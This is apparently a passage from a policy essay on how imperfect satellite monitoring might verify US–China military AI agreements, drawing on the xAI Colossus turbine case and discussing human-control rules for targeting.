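An American case shows how imperfect monitoring can change behaviour. FAS recounts that in April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, where permits were on offer for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs exposed the extra turbines without showing what the computers inside were doing. But unlike xAI, the PLA does not have to deal with local residents and regulators.

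Partial detection might not deter a breach. If China's leaders thought that a secret model would give them a decisive military advantage, perhaps no realistic penalty would deter them. Any penalty would also depend on foreign governments acting on incomplete evidence. The American response to the tremor at Lop Nur was slow and isolated, so a Chinese official could reasonably expect an ambiguous satellite image of a data centre to prompt an even weaker response.

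If the army broke a promise without Xi's approval, detection from abroad could also alert him to the breach. An American complaint with coordinates and a photograph would reach him without passing through officers who have reasons to hide bad news. He might suspect an American trick, but he could order his own investigators into the building, and they could check without difficulty whether it contained 100,000 chips.

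Partial detection is almost no help with the human-control rule, because the chance of discovering a breach is close to zero. The two armies could exchange the orders they had issued and demonstrate how an officer approves a target. That would show that the approval step exists, but not that anyone would use it in a war.
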